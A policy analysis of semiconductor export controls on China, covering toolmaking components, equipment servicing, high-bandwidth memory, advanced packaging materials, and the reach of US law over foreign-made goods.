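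McGuire told the subcommittee that the larger gap is in allied countries, which still let their companies sell most components to Chinese toolmakers. Toolmakers often design their machines to accept subsystems from several vendors, so a Chinese toolmaker that can no longer buy an American generator may be able to use a Japanese or European one with limited redesign.

Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, described to Nikkei Asia a kind of backfill in which American suppliers lose sales while listed Chinese toolmakers keep building tools with European and Japanese parts.

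The toolmakers' results for 2025, the first full year after the December 2024 listings, give some support to this view. Nikkei Asia reports that China's leading toolmakers, including Naura, AMEC, ACM Research and Piotech, all had record revenue and profits. Naura took in 27.1 billion yuan in the first three quarters, against 6.05 billion yuan in the whole of 2020. If the loss of American parts had stopped production lines, revenue and profits should have fallen. However, the results don't show where the replacement parts came from, and some companies may have been using up stocks bought before the rules changed.

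### Six components and how replaceable they are

The case for controlling a component is strongest where few companies make it and Chinese versions perform poorly. Six components come up often in this debate. Three are used mainly in lithography and inspection tools, and the other three in etching and deposition tools that use plasma, an electrically charged gas.

A DUV immersion machine gets its light from an excimer laser, which passes an electric discharge through a pressurised gas containing argon and fluorine. The two elements bind briefly, and as they separate they give off ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm. The laser must also narrow this light to almost a single wavelength, because lenses bend different wavelengths by different amounts and would blur the pattern. ChinaTalk names two suppliers of these lasers: Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of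 Japan. Beijing RSLaser is the main Chinese candidate to replace them, but there is little public evidence of how long its lasers run or how steady their light is.

The optics shape the light and shrink the pattern onto the wafer. McGuire says that a flaw the size of a bacterium in a DUV lens would destroy the image. ASML's dependence on Carl Zeiss SMT shows how hard it is to find a second supplier at this level. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Chinese toolmakers lack optics of comparable quality and have looked for novel but less efficient workarounds. One Chinese supplier, ZETOP, is a subsidiary of the state-owned toolmaker SiCarrier. Optics are probably the clearest chokepoint among the six, but the leading supplier is German, so a control on American parts alone would do little.

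In an EUV machine, a high-energy laser fires 50,000 times a second at droplets of molten tin, turning them into a plasma that emits the EUV light. Trumpf of Germany makes this laser for ASML. Inspection tools use smaller lasers to find defects on wafers. China has a large laser industry that serves factories and hospitals, so a control on "lasers" would cover far too much. A useful rule would have to specify the wavelength, power, stability and pulse rate that chipmaking requires.

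An electrostatic chuck holds the wafer inside a plasma tool. Electrodes within a ceramic plate carry a voltage, and the attraction pulls the wafer flat without clamps that could shed particles. The chuck also controls the wafer's temperature, usually with heaters or coolant in the plate and a thin layer of helium behind the wafer. If one side of the wafer is hotter, the tool may cut too deep there. The main independent makers are Japanese, including Shinko Electric, NGK, Toto and Kyocera, while large toolmakers also develop their own chucks. China has its own suppliers, such as U-Precision of Beijing, but independent data on their performance is scarce.

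A radio-frequency (RF) generator supplies the power that turns gas into plasma. MKS and Advanced Energy of the United States are leading suppliers, which compete with companies such as Trumpf, Comet of Switzerland and Daihen of Japan. Most of these companies also make the impedance matching network that sits between the generator and the chamber, because the two devices must work closely together.

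The matching network is necessary because a load absorbs all the power sent to it only when its impedance, or resistance to alternating current, matches the value the generator is designed for, usually 50 ohms. For a simple resistive load of *Z* ohms, the share of power reflected is ((*Z* − 50) / (*Z* + 50))². A plasma chamber with an impedance of 5 ohms would reflect (−45/55)², or about 67 per cent of the power. The network adjusts capacitors or coils to bring the impedance at the generator close to 50 ohms. It must readjust whenever the gas, pressure or power changes, which happens many times a second in some etching recipes. If it adjusts too slowly, the plasma becomes unstable and the wafers come out uneven.

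Chinese companies make generators and matching networks, as well as etching and deposition tools that ChinaTalk places at or near the level that advanced chips require. But a good Chinese etching tool may contain a foreign generator, so the tool's quality is weak evidence of the quality of Chinese components. An executive at a Taiwanese chip equipment company told Nikkei Asia that every foreign tool, material and component now has a Chinese version, though it may be less durable and reliable and perform less well. The remark is not a measurement, but it suggests that policymakers should ask whether a Chinese part works well in large numbers, not just whether it exists.

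In February 2026, eight House members from both parties, including the chairman and the senior Democrat of the Foreign Affairs Committee, signed a letter that used electrostatic chucks as its example of the American and allied subcomponents that China exploits (full text in Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Chairman Mast Lead Letter*, 2026). Because so many chucks come from Japan, the example supports the letter's request for allied controls much better than it would support an American control alone.

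### A parts list, an end-use rule or more listed companies

The signatories asked the State and Commerce Departments to press allies for countrywide controls on all equipment and subcomponents "that China cannot produce indigenously". Under these controls, governments would publish a list of components, and anyone sending one to China would need a licence. The Select Committee suggests that BIS could publish a proposed rule, take confidential advice from toolmakers about which components are critical, and update the list every year. Confidentiality would matter because toolmakers do not usually tell competitors who supplies their parts.

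A second design would strengthen the end-use rule. BIS could extend it again to EAR99 parts, and allies could adopt their own rules. A third design would add more toolmakers, subsidiaries and purchasing companies to the Entity List. McGuire wants to list every Chinese toolmaker and all its affiliates, and to apply a foreign direct product rule so that the listings would also block components from allied countries. The table compares how the three designs would treat a laser for DUV lithography, an ordinary vacuum valve, and a generator that reaches China through a distributor.

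| Design | DUV lithography laser | Ordinary vacuum valve | Generator sold through a distributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countrywide list of parts | The seller needs a licence for any buyer in China | The list leaves it out, or else blocks many unrelated sales | The licence requirement applies to any distributor in China |
| End-use rule | The seller needs a licence if it knows the laser will go into a covered use | The rule can restrict sales for toolmaking and allow the rest | The seller may not know who the final user is |
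| Longer Entity List | The seller needs a licence if a listed company is involved | A listed toolmaker faces a restriction; other buyers do not | An unlisted distributor can conceal a listed customer |

The laser is a good candidate for a countrywide list because few companies make it and it has few uses outside chip plants. BIS would still need to draft the control carefully, because eye surgeons also use 193 nm excimer lasers. Surgical lasers have lower power and do not need such a narrow band of wavelengths, so BIS could set technical limits that exclude them. A countrywide control would also stop plants that make ordinary chips from getting replacement lasers, unless the rule exempted those plants. An exempted plant could then ask for more lasers than it needed and pass on the surplus.

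A list of controlled components works poorly for vacuum valves. Drug companies, laboratories and solar panel makers use similar valves, and many companies can produce them, so a countrywide control would burden all this trade for very little gain. An end-use rule is more precise in principle, but a valve maker would have to find out what each Chinese customer builds, often to sell a cheap part. The Entity List is easier for the seller to follow because it only has to check names. But a listed toolmaker could probably replace the valve with a Chinese one, and none of the three types of control would slow it down much.

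Sales through distributors are the hardest case. Suppose an American company sells a generator to a distributor in Singapore, which resells it to a listed toolmaker in Shanghai. The generator is still subject to the EAR, so the resale needs a licence. But if the distributor lies about its customer, the American seller may have no reason to suspect anything. BIS added eight red flags in its December 2024 rule to help exporters notice such cases. A countrywide list removes the need to identify the final user when a shipment is clearly going to China, but it does not stop a distributor in a third country from hiding the destination.

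Checks inside China would not solve this problem. According to the House letter, American officials need permission from the Chinese authorities for each visit, may wait weeks or months for it, and travel under escort by Chinese security personnel. That would give a buyer plenty of time to move a component, and a generator is much easier to move than a lithography machine. Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025) reports that witnesses at the November hearing also warned of staff shortages at BIS. A shortage would weaken an end-use rule most, because such a rule requires officials to investigate what buyers do with their goods.

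A combination therefore seems better than any one design. A short countrywide list would suit lithography lasers, optics and other parts that few companies can make. The Entity List would suit parts with many uses, since it affects only the named buyers. An end-use rule would mainly cover toolmakers that BIS has not yet listed. The combination would still fail for any part that a Japanese or European company could supply freely.

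Someone would also have to keep the countrywide list up to date. Once China makes a part in volume at comparable quality, the part is no longer a chokepoint, and controlling it reduces suppliers' sales while denying China little. A June 2026 amendment posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) would require yearly reviews of chokepoint tools. Reviewing components would be harder because there are many more of them. McGuire says a single EUV machine contains more than 100,000 parts.

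The House letter also proposes forbidding the use of American components in chokepoint tools bound for China if allies miss a deadline. This would target allied toolmakers such as ASML, with the aim of keeping their finished tools out of China. It could work faster than a control on Chinese toolmakers because, according to McGuire, the advanced tools of ASML and Tokyo Electron depend on some components that only American companies make. It would also put pressure directly on allied companies and give them a reason to look for non-American suppliers.

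### Replacement parts and servicing

All these designs deal mainly with new tools, but Fedasiuk and Torres count several hundred DUV lithography machines already in China. These machines need constant upkeep, and ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' plants to calibrate tools, do preventive maintenance and replace worn parts.

American companies stopped on-site and remote support at China's advanced plants after the US restrictions of October 2022. According to McGuire, allied companies still had staff at SMIC and Huawei sites in November 2025. Support can also take the form of software, and BIS clarified in its December 2024 rule that a key that unlocks a machine, or renews the right to use it, falls under controls that correspond to those on the machine.

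ASML has a repair centre in Beijing. The Select Committee found that in 2023 and 2024 the company applied for several US licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers linked to Huawei. BIS had approved none of the applications the committee reviewed. But most of ASML's exports leave from the Netherlands and need no US licence, so the lack of approval blocked only part of the supply.

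Parts can improve a machine as well as repair it. The House letter cites Financial Times reporting that Chinese companies are upgrading imported tools, probably beyond the limits in export controls. A control on replacement parts could therefore also prevent some upgrades. Customs officers and exporters would have to tell an upgrade from a like-for-like replacement, which is difficult if both fit the same machine.

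McGuire proposes to stop allied companies from servicing tools in advanced Chinese plants through General Prohibition 10, a part of the EAR that forbids anyone to service or use an item they know is connected with a violation. BIS would issue guidance that these plants have probably obtained tools illegally or are likely to make chips in violation of the rules. Companies would then need a licence to service tools there. The Select Committee supports this approach. An allied company could reasonably object that BIS had presumed a violation without proving one. The MATCH Act, as introduced in April 2026, would instead give allies a deadline to impose their own restrictions on servicing.

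### Whether the machines would fail within a year

ChinaTalk reports that some unnamed experts claim all of China's advanced tools would stop working within a year if ASML and Tokyo Electron withdrew their engineers and parts. McGuire makes the similar but less exact claim that China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML. Neither source gives failure rates or repair records.

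Some DUV lithography machines could plausibly stop working after about a year without replacement parts, because their lasers wear out. The laser commonly fires about 6,000 pulses a second. If it fires a third of the time, it produces about 63 billion pulses a year (6,000 × 31.5 million seconds ÷ 3). Manufacturers typically rate the laser's gas chamber for tens of billions of pulses, so a busy machine may need a new chamber roughly every year. Without one, the machine would stop even if every other part still worked.

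A counterargument is that much of the help toolmakers provide would stay in China even if they left. According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron recruit most of their field engineers locally, and the industry also relies on subcontractors, which would be Chinese companies. If the foreign employers left, Chinese plants could hire the same people at higher pay. ASML also sends some specialists from the Netherlands and elsewhere, who would be harder to replace.

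Parts are harder to get than labour, but there are several possible sources. RSLaser might supply light sources. Unofficial vendors sell parts based on leaked designs. A chip industry executive told Nikkei Asia that Chinese companies already take consumable parts from one machine to repair others. The bill's original wording also left open whether Cymer and Gigaphoton would have to stop delivering lasers if ASML could no longer work on the machines.

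American tools offer a partial test of the claim. Their makers have given no support at China's advanced plants since October 2022, apart from any work under licence, but SMIC kept making 7 nm chips. It must have kept some of its American tools running without official help or replaced them with tools from Japan or China. This is evidence against a general collapse within a year, but it is weaker evidence about lithography, because ASML continued to provide support and no proven Chinese replacement exists.

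A country with several hundred DUV machines could strip many of them for parts and still make the roughly 133,000 wafers that Huawei needs for its 2026 target, provided that it reserved the rest for advanced chips. Running at its theoretical rate, with 100 exposures per wafer, one machine could process about 24,000 wafers a year, so six would be enough to meet the target. At a tenth of that rate, it would take about 55.

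This calculation assumes that the surviving machines stay accurate. Multipatterning requires each exposure to line up with the last within a few nanometres, and a poorly calibrated machine may still print ordinary chips long after it has become useless for 7 nm ones. A servicing ban would therefore probably reduce the yield of advanced chips before it stopped the machines. The most likely result is a gradual decline over several years, which would be slower if RSLaser or unofficial vendors could supply replacement lasers.

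A complete ban would also remove the toolmakers' staff from the plants, where BIS has cited their presence as a safeguard. The Select Committee would allow BIS to license servicing when needed to protect the integrity of a controlled machine, such as some lithography machines. These licences would keep ASML engineers in certain plants but would also help those plants keep their most important tools working.

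## Controls on advanced packaging and its materials

A fully equipped chip plant produces only bare dies. To turn these into accelerators, China also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a way to join it to the processor. The United States restricts HBM for this reason, and by autumn 2026 a shortage of it was holding back Chinese AI chipmakers. The films, resins and glass cloth that hold a package together also come from a few companies, mostly Japanese, but these materials would be much harder to control.

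### How an accelerator is packaged

The method varies between companies. For a device like the Nvidia H200, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The memory maker etches deep, narrow holes into wafers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. It lines the holes with an insulator and fills them with copper to form through-silicon vias.
2. It glues each wafer to a stiff carrier and grinds away the back until the silicon is a few dozen micrometres thick. A last etch exposes the ends of the copper.
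3. It cuts up the wafers and stacks eight or twelve memory dies on a base die, which passes data to the processor. Tiny solder bumps join the layers, and a resin or film fills the gaps.
4. On another wafer, a foundry makes the interposer, the slab of silicon whose fine wiring connects the processor to the memory.
5. The packaging company bonds the processor and the HBM stacks to the interposer by melting the solder bumps beneath them. A liquid resin called underfill flows into the gaps, and a moulding compound encases the chips.
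6. The company thins the interposer from below, adds larger bumps and mounts the assembly on a substrate, whose coarser wiring leads to the circuit board. More underfill goes into this second gap.
7. It attaches a lid or stiffening frame and a grid of solder balls, then tests the device.

The materials matter because silicon and substrate shrink by different amounts as the solder cools. Silicon changes length by about 3 parts per million for each degree, and an ordinary substrate by about 12. If an interposer 50 mm wide and its substrate cool by 200 °C, the substrate shrinks more than the silicon by (12 − 3) × 10⁻⁶ × 25 mm × 200, or 0.045 mm, over the 25 mm from centre to edge. The bumps between them are usually less than 0.1 mm high, so this is enough to crack them or warp the whole package. Underfill spreads the strain over the full surface, and a substrate that shrinks less reduces the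 strain.

### Which steps limit output

HBM is hard to make because a stack works only if every layer does. If each layer of a twelve-layer stack has a 99 per cent chance of being sound, 89 per cent of the stacks work (0.99¹²). At 95 per cent per layer, only 54 per cent do. Memory makers test dies before stacking them, but thinning and bonding can still damage a good die. The packaging company then faces the same problem at higher cost, because one bad connection in an H200 can ruin all six HBM stacks along with the processor.

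The interposer is easier to make because its wiring is coarse compared with that of modern chips. Older plants can produce it with tools that the United States doesn't control countrywide. TSMC was short of packaging capacity from 2023 onwards, but mainly because demand for accelerators grew faster than it could add production lines.

China would need much less packaging capacity than TSMC has. A 300 mm wafer yields about 16 of the large interposers that recent accelerators use. At that rate, Huawei's 2026 target, enough for about 800,000 accelerators, would take 50,000 wafers a year, or about 4,200 a month before losses. TSMC's packaging lines handle tens of thousands a month. China also has a large packaging industry, including JCET, Tongfu and SJ Semiconductor, which specialises in advanced packaging.

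For this reason, the share of close to 90 per cent that Akimitsu gives for the leading packaging firm is a poor measure of China's dependence. The figure covers the packaging of current accelerators for the world market, whereas Huawei can have its chips packaged in China, although it cannot yet source its HBM there.

### The control on high-bandwidth memory

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added an entry for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 3A090.c, to the Commerce Control List. It covers memory with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. This density is the bandwidth of the memory stack divided by the area of the stack, or by the area of the package if the stack is in its own package.

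The H200's six stacks deliver about 4,800 gigabytes a second, or 800 each. A stack of this generation measures about 11 mm by 11 mm, or 121 mm², so its density is about 6.6 gigabytes a second per mm², more than three times the limit.

BIS chose bandwidth density over total bandwidth so that a company could not escape the control by using a larger number of smaller stacks. Other memory falls well below the limit. A fast chip of GDDR7, the memory on gaming graphics cards, delivers about 128 gigabytes a second from a 168 mm² package, a density of 0.76. A Chinese designer could use such chips in an accelerator without triggering the HBM control, but it would take 38 of them to match the memory bandwidth of one H200, far more than fit around a processor.

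CSIS puts the countrywide threshold at 3.3, not 2. In the rule itself, 3.3 is the upper limit for a licence exception. All HBM in production at the time exceeded a density of 2, so the control covers even HBM2, a generation from 2016. An HBM2 stack with a bandwidth of 256 gigabytes a second and an area of 92 mm² has a density of 2.8. A supplier can still send it to China without a licence, but only under strict conditions:

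- The supplier must have its headquarters in the United States or a close ally and must not have a Chinese parent.
- The company that designed the final device must buy the memory directly, with no distributor in between.
- The memory must go straight to the packaging site, which cannot be a plant that makes advanced-node chips.
- The finished device must stay below the performance limits for AI chips, apart from some work covered by a temporary licence.

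If the packaging company is from neither the United States nor a listed allied or partner country, it must return the finished devices to the memory supplier, which counts the stacks inside. Suppose a supplier sends 10,000 stacks and gets back devices containing 9,850. The 1.5 per cent shortfall exceeds the permitted 1 per cent, so the supplier must resolve it before shipping anything more to that customer. If it can't, it has 60 days to report the shortfall to BIS.

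Suppliers need a licence for anything denser. BIS applies a presumption of denial to Chinese-owned buyers, including those outside China, and a presumption of approval to foreign-owned companies operating in China. As CSIS explains, the rule also covers Samsung and SK Hynix because they make their HBM with American tools.

The control's two weaknesses are that it came late and that BIS, which released the rule on 2 December 2024, gave exporters until 31 December to comply. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that China had already stockpiled about 13 million Samsung stacks. That would be enough for about 1.6 million Huawei Ascend 910C accelerators, at eight stacks each.

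The second weakness is that 3A090.c covers HBM only as a separate item. Once a company has packaged it with a processor, the processor's performance determines whether the device needs a licence. A buyer could therefore pair HBM with a weak processor, import the device legally and remove the memory. SemiAnalysis alleged in 2025 that this had happened, with solder chosen to come apart easily. BIS did foresee a simpler version of this workaround, so the entry still covers HBM attached to a chip that serves only as its interface.

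Licensed sales of finished accelerators raise a related problem, because each H200 sold to China under the case-by-case policy of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) contains HBM that a Chinese company could not buy separately. At six stacks each, the nearly 880,000 chips approved but not shipped by May 2026 would have brought in about 5.3 million stacks. Most buyers would surely use the chips intact, but China would still benefit from the memory.

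### Tools for stacking and packaging

To stop China from making its own HBM, BIS also restricted two kinds of etching tool countrywide. The first makes the holes for through-silicon vias. BIS controls it if its maker designed it for holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, it etches faster than 7 micrometres a minute, and the result varies by less than 2 per cent. A hole 5 micrometres wide and 50 deep meets the first condition, and etching it at 7 micrometres a minute would take about seven minutes. BIS believes these limits cover advanced packaging and exclude the vias in older products such as image sensors, but it gives no examples.

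The second kind of tool does the final etch on the back of the wafer to expose the copper. Grinding leaves the wafer uneven in thickness, and the controlled tools compensate for this and stop at a precise depth. BIS also restricted design software for multi-chip packages if the software can plan complex three-dimensional layouts and simulate electrical interference between the chips.

The rule added no countrywide control on the bonders that stack the dies or on ordinary grinding and moulding machines. Most of the leading suppliers of these machines are outside the United States, including Hanmi of South Korea, Besi of the Netherlands, ASMPT of Singapore and Disco of Japan. HBM bonders are better candidates for control than most packaging tools because only a few companies can place thin dies accurately at high speed, but the same machines stack memory for ordinary servers.

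The end-use control on advanced-node plants is a partial substitute, but it does not cover later packaging steps that do not change the chip's technology level. It may therefore not apply to a company that only bonds finished dies.

Memory plants have a harder time avoiding the controls. The rules once classed DRAM as advanced by the spacing of its circuits, so a plant could stack older DRAM into HBM without counting as an advanced-node plant. The December 2024 rule replaced that test with limits on cell size and memory density. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), BIS revised the DRAM figures again the following month. The revised definition also covers any DRAM die with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, which is a direct way to identify HBM.

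In December 2024, BIS also closed a gap in its end-use control on companies that develop chipmaking tools in China. The control had covered only tools for the "front end", the work on the wafer before packaging, so a Chinese company could avoid it by claiming that a controlled type of tool was for packaging. BIS made the change partly because parts bought for packaging tools could end up in front-end tools.

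### Who vouches for a chip

The January 2025 foundry rule instead targets restricted customers that get allied foundries to make their processors under false descriptions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. But BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits, and that foundries often could not check their customers' claims. Some contracts barred the foundry from examining the design.

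Packaging made this worse because a customer could order several modest dies from a foundry and have another company join them into one powerful device. TSMC's 7 nm process fits about 91 million transistors in a square millimetre, so a 300 mm² die has about 27 billion, and two such dies in one package have about 55 billion.

This is why the rule presumes that advanced logic chips are restricted. A foundry or packaging company can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

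1. The designer is on an approved list or has a temporary status called "authorized". The original approved list has 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, and none from China.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished device has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. One of 24 approved packaging companies, such as ASE, Amkor or TSMC, packages the chip and gives the same assurance.

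The transistor count applies to the whole package, so the two-die device would fail even though each die would pass alone. ArentFox Schiff notes that the limit for chips without HBM rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. This leaves room for ordinary phone and computer chips to gain transistors, while the limit for a device with HBM stays at 30 billion.

Designers from Taiwan and certain allied countries can have authorized status if they agree to let the foundry report on them to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) every quarter. They had until 13 April 2026 to apply for full approval, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer is authorized only if it has applied, and only for 180 days from its application. BIS expected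 the extra time to lead to about 20 more approved designers. The November 2026 change tightened the rule for designers from China and some other countries.

The design of this rule is useful beyond finished chips. Officials do not have to prove that a customer is lying, because the burden of proof falls on a company that can count the dies in the package. But the rule can only stop orders that go through foundries and packagers within reach of US law. It cannot stop SMIC from making a processor and a Chinese company from packaging it, so the memory control matters much more for those devices.

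### China's progress in making HBM

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, is the main candidate to replace Korean HBM. It was developing HBM3E, the generation used in the H200, as early as 2024. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, published in October 2026, cites two people familiar with CXMT's plans who put its yield at 20 to 30 per cent, against around 70 per cent at SK Hynix. One of them expected limited production within two months. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that production has begun in small quantities.

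The gap in yield may come from fairly small differences at each step. If losses were spread evenly across eight layers, a yield of 25 per cent would mean that each layer succeeded about 84 per cent of the time (0.84⁸ ≈ 0.25), while SK Hynix's 70 per cent would mean about 96 per cent per layer. CXMT could therefore improve quickly by fixing one or two faulty steps, though it could also get stuck if the fix required a tool it cannot buy.

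CXMT probably has enough memory wafers. At eight stacks each, 800,000 accelerators need 6.4 million good stacks, so at a 25 per cent yield CXMT would have to start 25.6 million. With eight dies per stack and about 520 dies per wafer, that takes roughly 33,000 wafers a month. Outside estimates put CXMT's total capacity above 200,000 a month. A poor yield would be expensive, but a company with state support could afford it. CXMT is probably limited more by how many stacks it can etch, thin and bond, and the tool controls apply to those steps.

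HBM is still scarce in China. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) found that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November. Huawei was shipping accelerators with own-brand HBM but had not identified the manufacturer. Reuters' sources said that Chinese chipmakers were increasingly buying HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price, but still could not get enough to increase output. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers had raised prices by 20 to 50 per cent.

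The control is probably responsible for a good part of Chinese buyers' difficulty in getting HBM, because the worldwide shortage in 2026 doesn't explain why they had to use unofficial channels. But the shortage might have made HBM hard for them to get even without the control. All of this evidence comes from anonymous sources and incomplete data.

### The main packaging materials and their suppliers

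Because targeting HBM has been successful, some advocates of tighter controls are looking at the other components and materials that go into a package. Market share figures for these materials are approximate because they come mostly from suppliers and the trade press.

Insulating build-up film separates the copper layers of a substrate. The substrate maker presses a sheet of film onto the board, drills tiny holes in it with a laser, plates copper on top and repeats the process. The standard product is Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF), which the Japanese food company Ajinomoto developed from its work on amino acid chemistry. Estimates usually put Ajinomoto's share of the market above 95 per cent. Sekisui Chemical, also Japanese, is one of the few other suppliers. Substrates that use the film ran short from 2020 to 2022, which delayed processors, network equipment and game consoles. The main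 cause was a lack of substrate factories, not of film. In China, Huazheng New Material and a few smaller companies have developed similar films, but there is little public evidence that anyone uses them in large accelerators.

Low-expansion glass cloth stiffens the core of the substrate. Nittobo of Japan makes the leading product, T-glass, which expands about half as much as ordinary glass fibre when heated. Trade estimates put its share as high as about 90 per cent. If the cloth reduced a substrate's expansion from 12 to 8 parts per million per degree, the mismatch at the edge of the 50 mm interposer would fall from 0.045 to 0.025 mm.

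This cloth is the material with the most serious recent shortage. Demand from AI companies outran supply in 2025 and 2026, and Nittobo's main new capacity was not due until 2027. Phone makers need the same cloth for the small substrates under their processors and memory. Nikkei Asia reported in January 2026 that Apple had turned to Grace Fabric Technology, a Chinese producer, and had asked a Japanese materials company to help Grace improve its quality. Another Chinese company, Taishan Fiberglass, also makes low-expansion cloth. Ordinary demand has therefore already created a shortage that gives Chinese suppliers a chance to qualify with the most demanding customers in electronics.

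Underfill and moulding compounds are mixtures of epoxy resin and fine mineral particles, which reduce how much the resin expands. The leading underfill makers are Namics and Resonac of Japan and Henkel of Germany, but no reliable public figures exist for their market shares. Sumitomo Bakelite of Japan claims about 40 per cent of the world market for moulding compounds, which protect nearly every kind of chip, from car sensors to phone memory. It also makes them in Suzhou, so part of the foreign supply is already inside China. Among Chinese companies, Huahai Chengke is a large maker of moulding compounds, and Darbond makes underfill. Both are stronger in ordinary chips than in HBM, where the resin must fill gaps of a few micrometres without leaving bubbles. Neither material has recently had a shortage as severe as that of glass cloth.

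Bonding materials include solder, the flux that cleans it, the temporary glue that holds thin wafers on their carriers, and the non-conductive film that some memory makers place between HBM layers. Resonac is a major supplier of this film and announced in 2024 that it would expand production of its main AI packaging materials by 3.5 to 5 times. Brewer Science of the United States and Tokyo Ohka of Japan make the temporary glue. China has many solder producers but is weaker in the specialised films and glues. A control on these products could become outdated, because memory makers are developing hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper without solder or film.

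Substrates are finished products, not raw materials. Ibiden and Shinko of Japan, Unimicron and Nan Ya of Taiwan, and AT&S of Austria have held roughly three-quarters of the market for build-up film substrates. Ibiden is the best-known supplier of substrates for AI accelerators. The same companies make substrates for processors in servers, personal computers and network switches. In China, Shennan Circuits, Fastprint and Access Semiconductor are moving into large substrates with many layers, which a single flaw can ruin. AT&S also runs a substrate plant in Chongqing.

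### Whether a material can be controlled like a tool

One advantage of controlling materials such as film is that factories use them up, unlike lithography machines, so a complete cutoff would stop production once stocks ran out.

An explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan, in July 1993 gave some idea of what a ban on packaging materials might do. The plant made well over half of the world's epoxy resin for chip packages. Memory prices jumped within days as buyers rushed to secure supplies. But chip production did not collapse, because companies had stocks and other suppliers increased output, and prices soon eased. A deliberate ban could last much longer than the repairs did, but it would give its target a stronger reason to prepare.

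Stockpiling could be easy because accelerators need so little film. An accelerator with a substrate 75 mm square and 16 layers of film would use 0.09 m² of it, so 800,000 accelerators would use 72,000 m². Even if the factory wasted half of what it bought, a year's supply would be 144,000 m². At a thickness of 0.03 mm, that is about 4 cubic metres of film, which would fit in a single shipping container with plenty of room for the backing sheets.

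Shelf life is the main limit on stockpiling. Glass cloth and solder keep fairly well, but build-up film, underfill and moulding compound slowly harden and need cold storage. Many of these products last only months to about a year. China could stockpile enough to cover that time, but it could not buy ten years' supply in advance the way it might with spare lenses or generators.

Resale is a larger problem, because the world's personal computers use far more film than Huawei would. A typical PC processor might have a 1,400 mm² substrate with eight layers of film, or about 0.011 m² of film in total. At that rate, 250 million computers would use 2.8 million m². Huawei's 72,000 m² would be less than 3 per cent of this, and a few substrate makers could divert that much without anyone noticing a change in their orders.

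Smuggling would also be profitable. Akimitsu argues that a higher price for an upstream input hardly matters when the input is a small part of the product's cost, so the threat is losing the supply altogether. If a material makes up 1 per cent of an accelerator's cost and its price triples, the total cost rises by only 2 per cent. HBM makes up roughly half of the manufacturing cost, so tripling its price would double the total. A control on HBM that smugglers can partly evade therefore still does some damage by raising the price, which a similar control on film would hardly do.

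### Control by grade, end use or named buyer

A countrywide control based on material grade could define low-expansion glass cloth by how much the glass expands when heated, or underfill by the size of its particles. These properties are easy to measure, but they do not separate AI from other uses, since the best glass cloth also goes into phones. A government would either block a large civilian trade or grant so many exceptions that the control had little effect.

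With an end-use control, the supplier would need a licence only if it knew that its product would go into an AI accelerator. Nittobo could rarely know this, because it sells cloth to laminate makers, which sell to substrate makers, which sell to packaging companies or chip designers. Intermediaries also weaken a control on named buyers, because an unlisted substrate maker can buy the film and deliver the finished board to Huawei.

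Substrates are different because the manufacturer builds each one to fit a particular chip. The manufacturer receives the layout of the connections, the package size and the position of each HBM stack, so it has good reason to know what the device is. BIS could presume that a large substrate with spaces for HBM is for a restricted accelerator unless an approved designer ordered it, much as it does now with logic chips.

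The table applies the three designs to a roll of build-up film and to a finished substrate.

| Design | Roll of film | Finished substrate | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By grade | Covers every buyer in China, including makers of PC and phone parts | Could set limits on size and number of layers, but would also affect server and network chips | Only possible; BIS has no such control aimed at packaging materials |
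| By end use | Supplier seldom knows the final chip | Manufacturer can usually tell from the design | Exists for items subject to the EAR that go to advanced-node plants; an extension to packaging plants is only possible |
| By named buyer | An unlisted company can buy it for a listed one | Works if the listed company orders directly, less well through a front company | Exists for items subject to the EAR sent to many companies on the Entity List, including Huawei |

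None of these designs appears to have become a proposed BIS rule or a bill that names packaging materials. The formal proposals, such as the House letter of February 2026 and the MATCH Act, concern tools and their components. The two existing controls in the table cover American materials, but most of the important materials are Japanese, and whether US law reaches those is a separate legal question. Japan could impose its own controls, as it did in 2019 when it tightened licensing for exports of three chip and display materials to South Korea, but it would have to weigh the risk that China would withhold minerals that Japanese companies need.

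If governments want to extend controls beyond HBM, substrates are the most practical next target. A substrate control would delay China less than the HBM control, because Chinese substrate makers are already improving and could keep buying Japanese film and glass cloth. It would also leave open how to treat substrates made at foreign-owned plants in China, such as the one in Chongqing.

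## When US law reaches goods made abroad

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) can apply to chips that a Taiwanese foundry makes with American machines, even if the foundry owns every patent in its process. An American patent does not by itself bring a foreign product under US export law, although the law is often described as covering anything built on US intellectual property. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, technology that appears in a published patent is not subject to the EAR. A Japanese company that follows such a patent to make packaging film may owe the patent's owner royalties, but it doesn't need an American export licence for that reason.

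US law can cover a foreign-made product under either of two rules. The de minimis rule covers products with more than a set share of controlled US content. The foreign direct product rule covers products made with certain US technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no US content.

### How much US content a product contains

The exporter calculates the share of US content as follows:

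US content (%) = value of controlled US content ÷ value of the foreign-made item × 100

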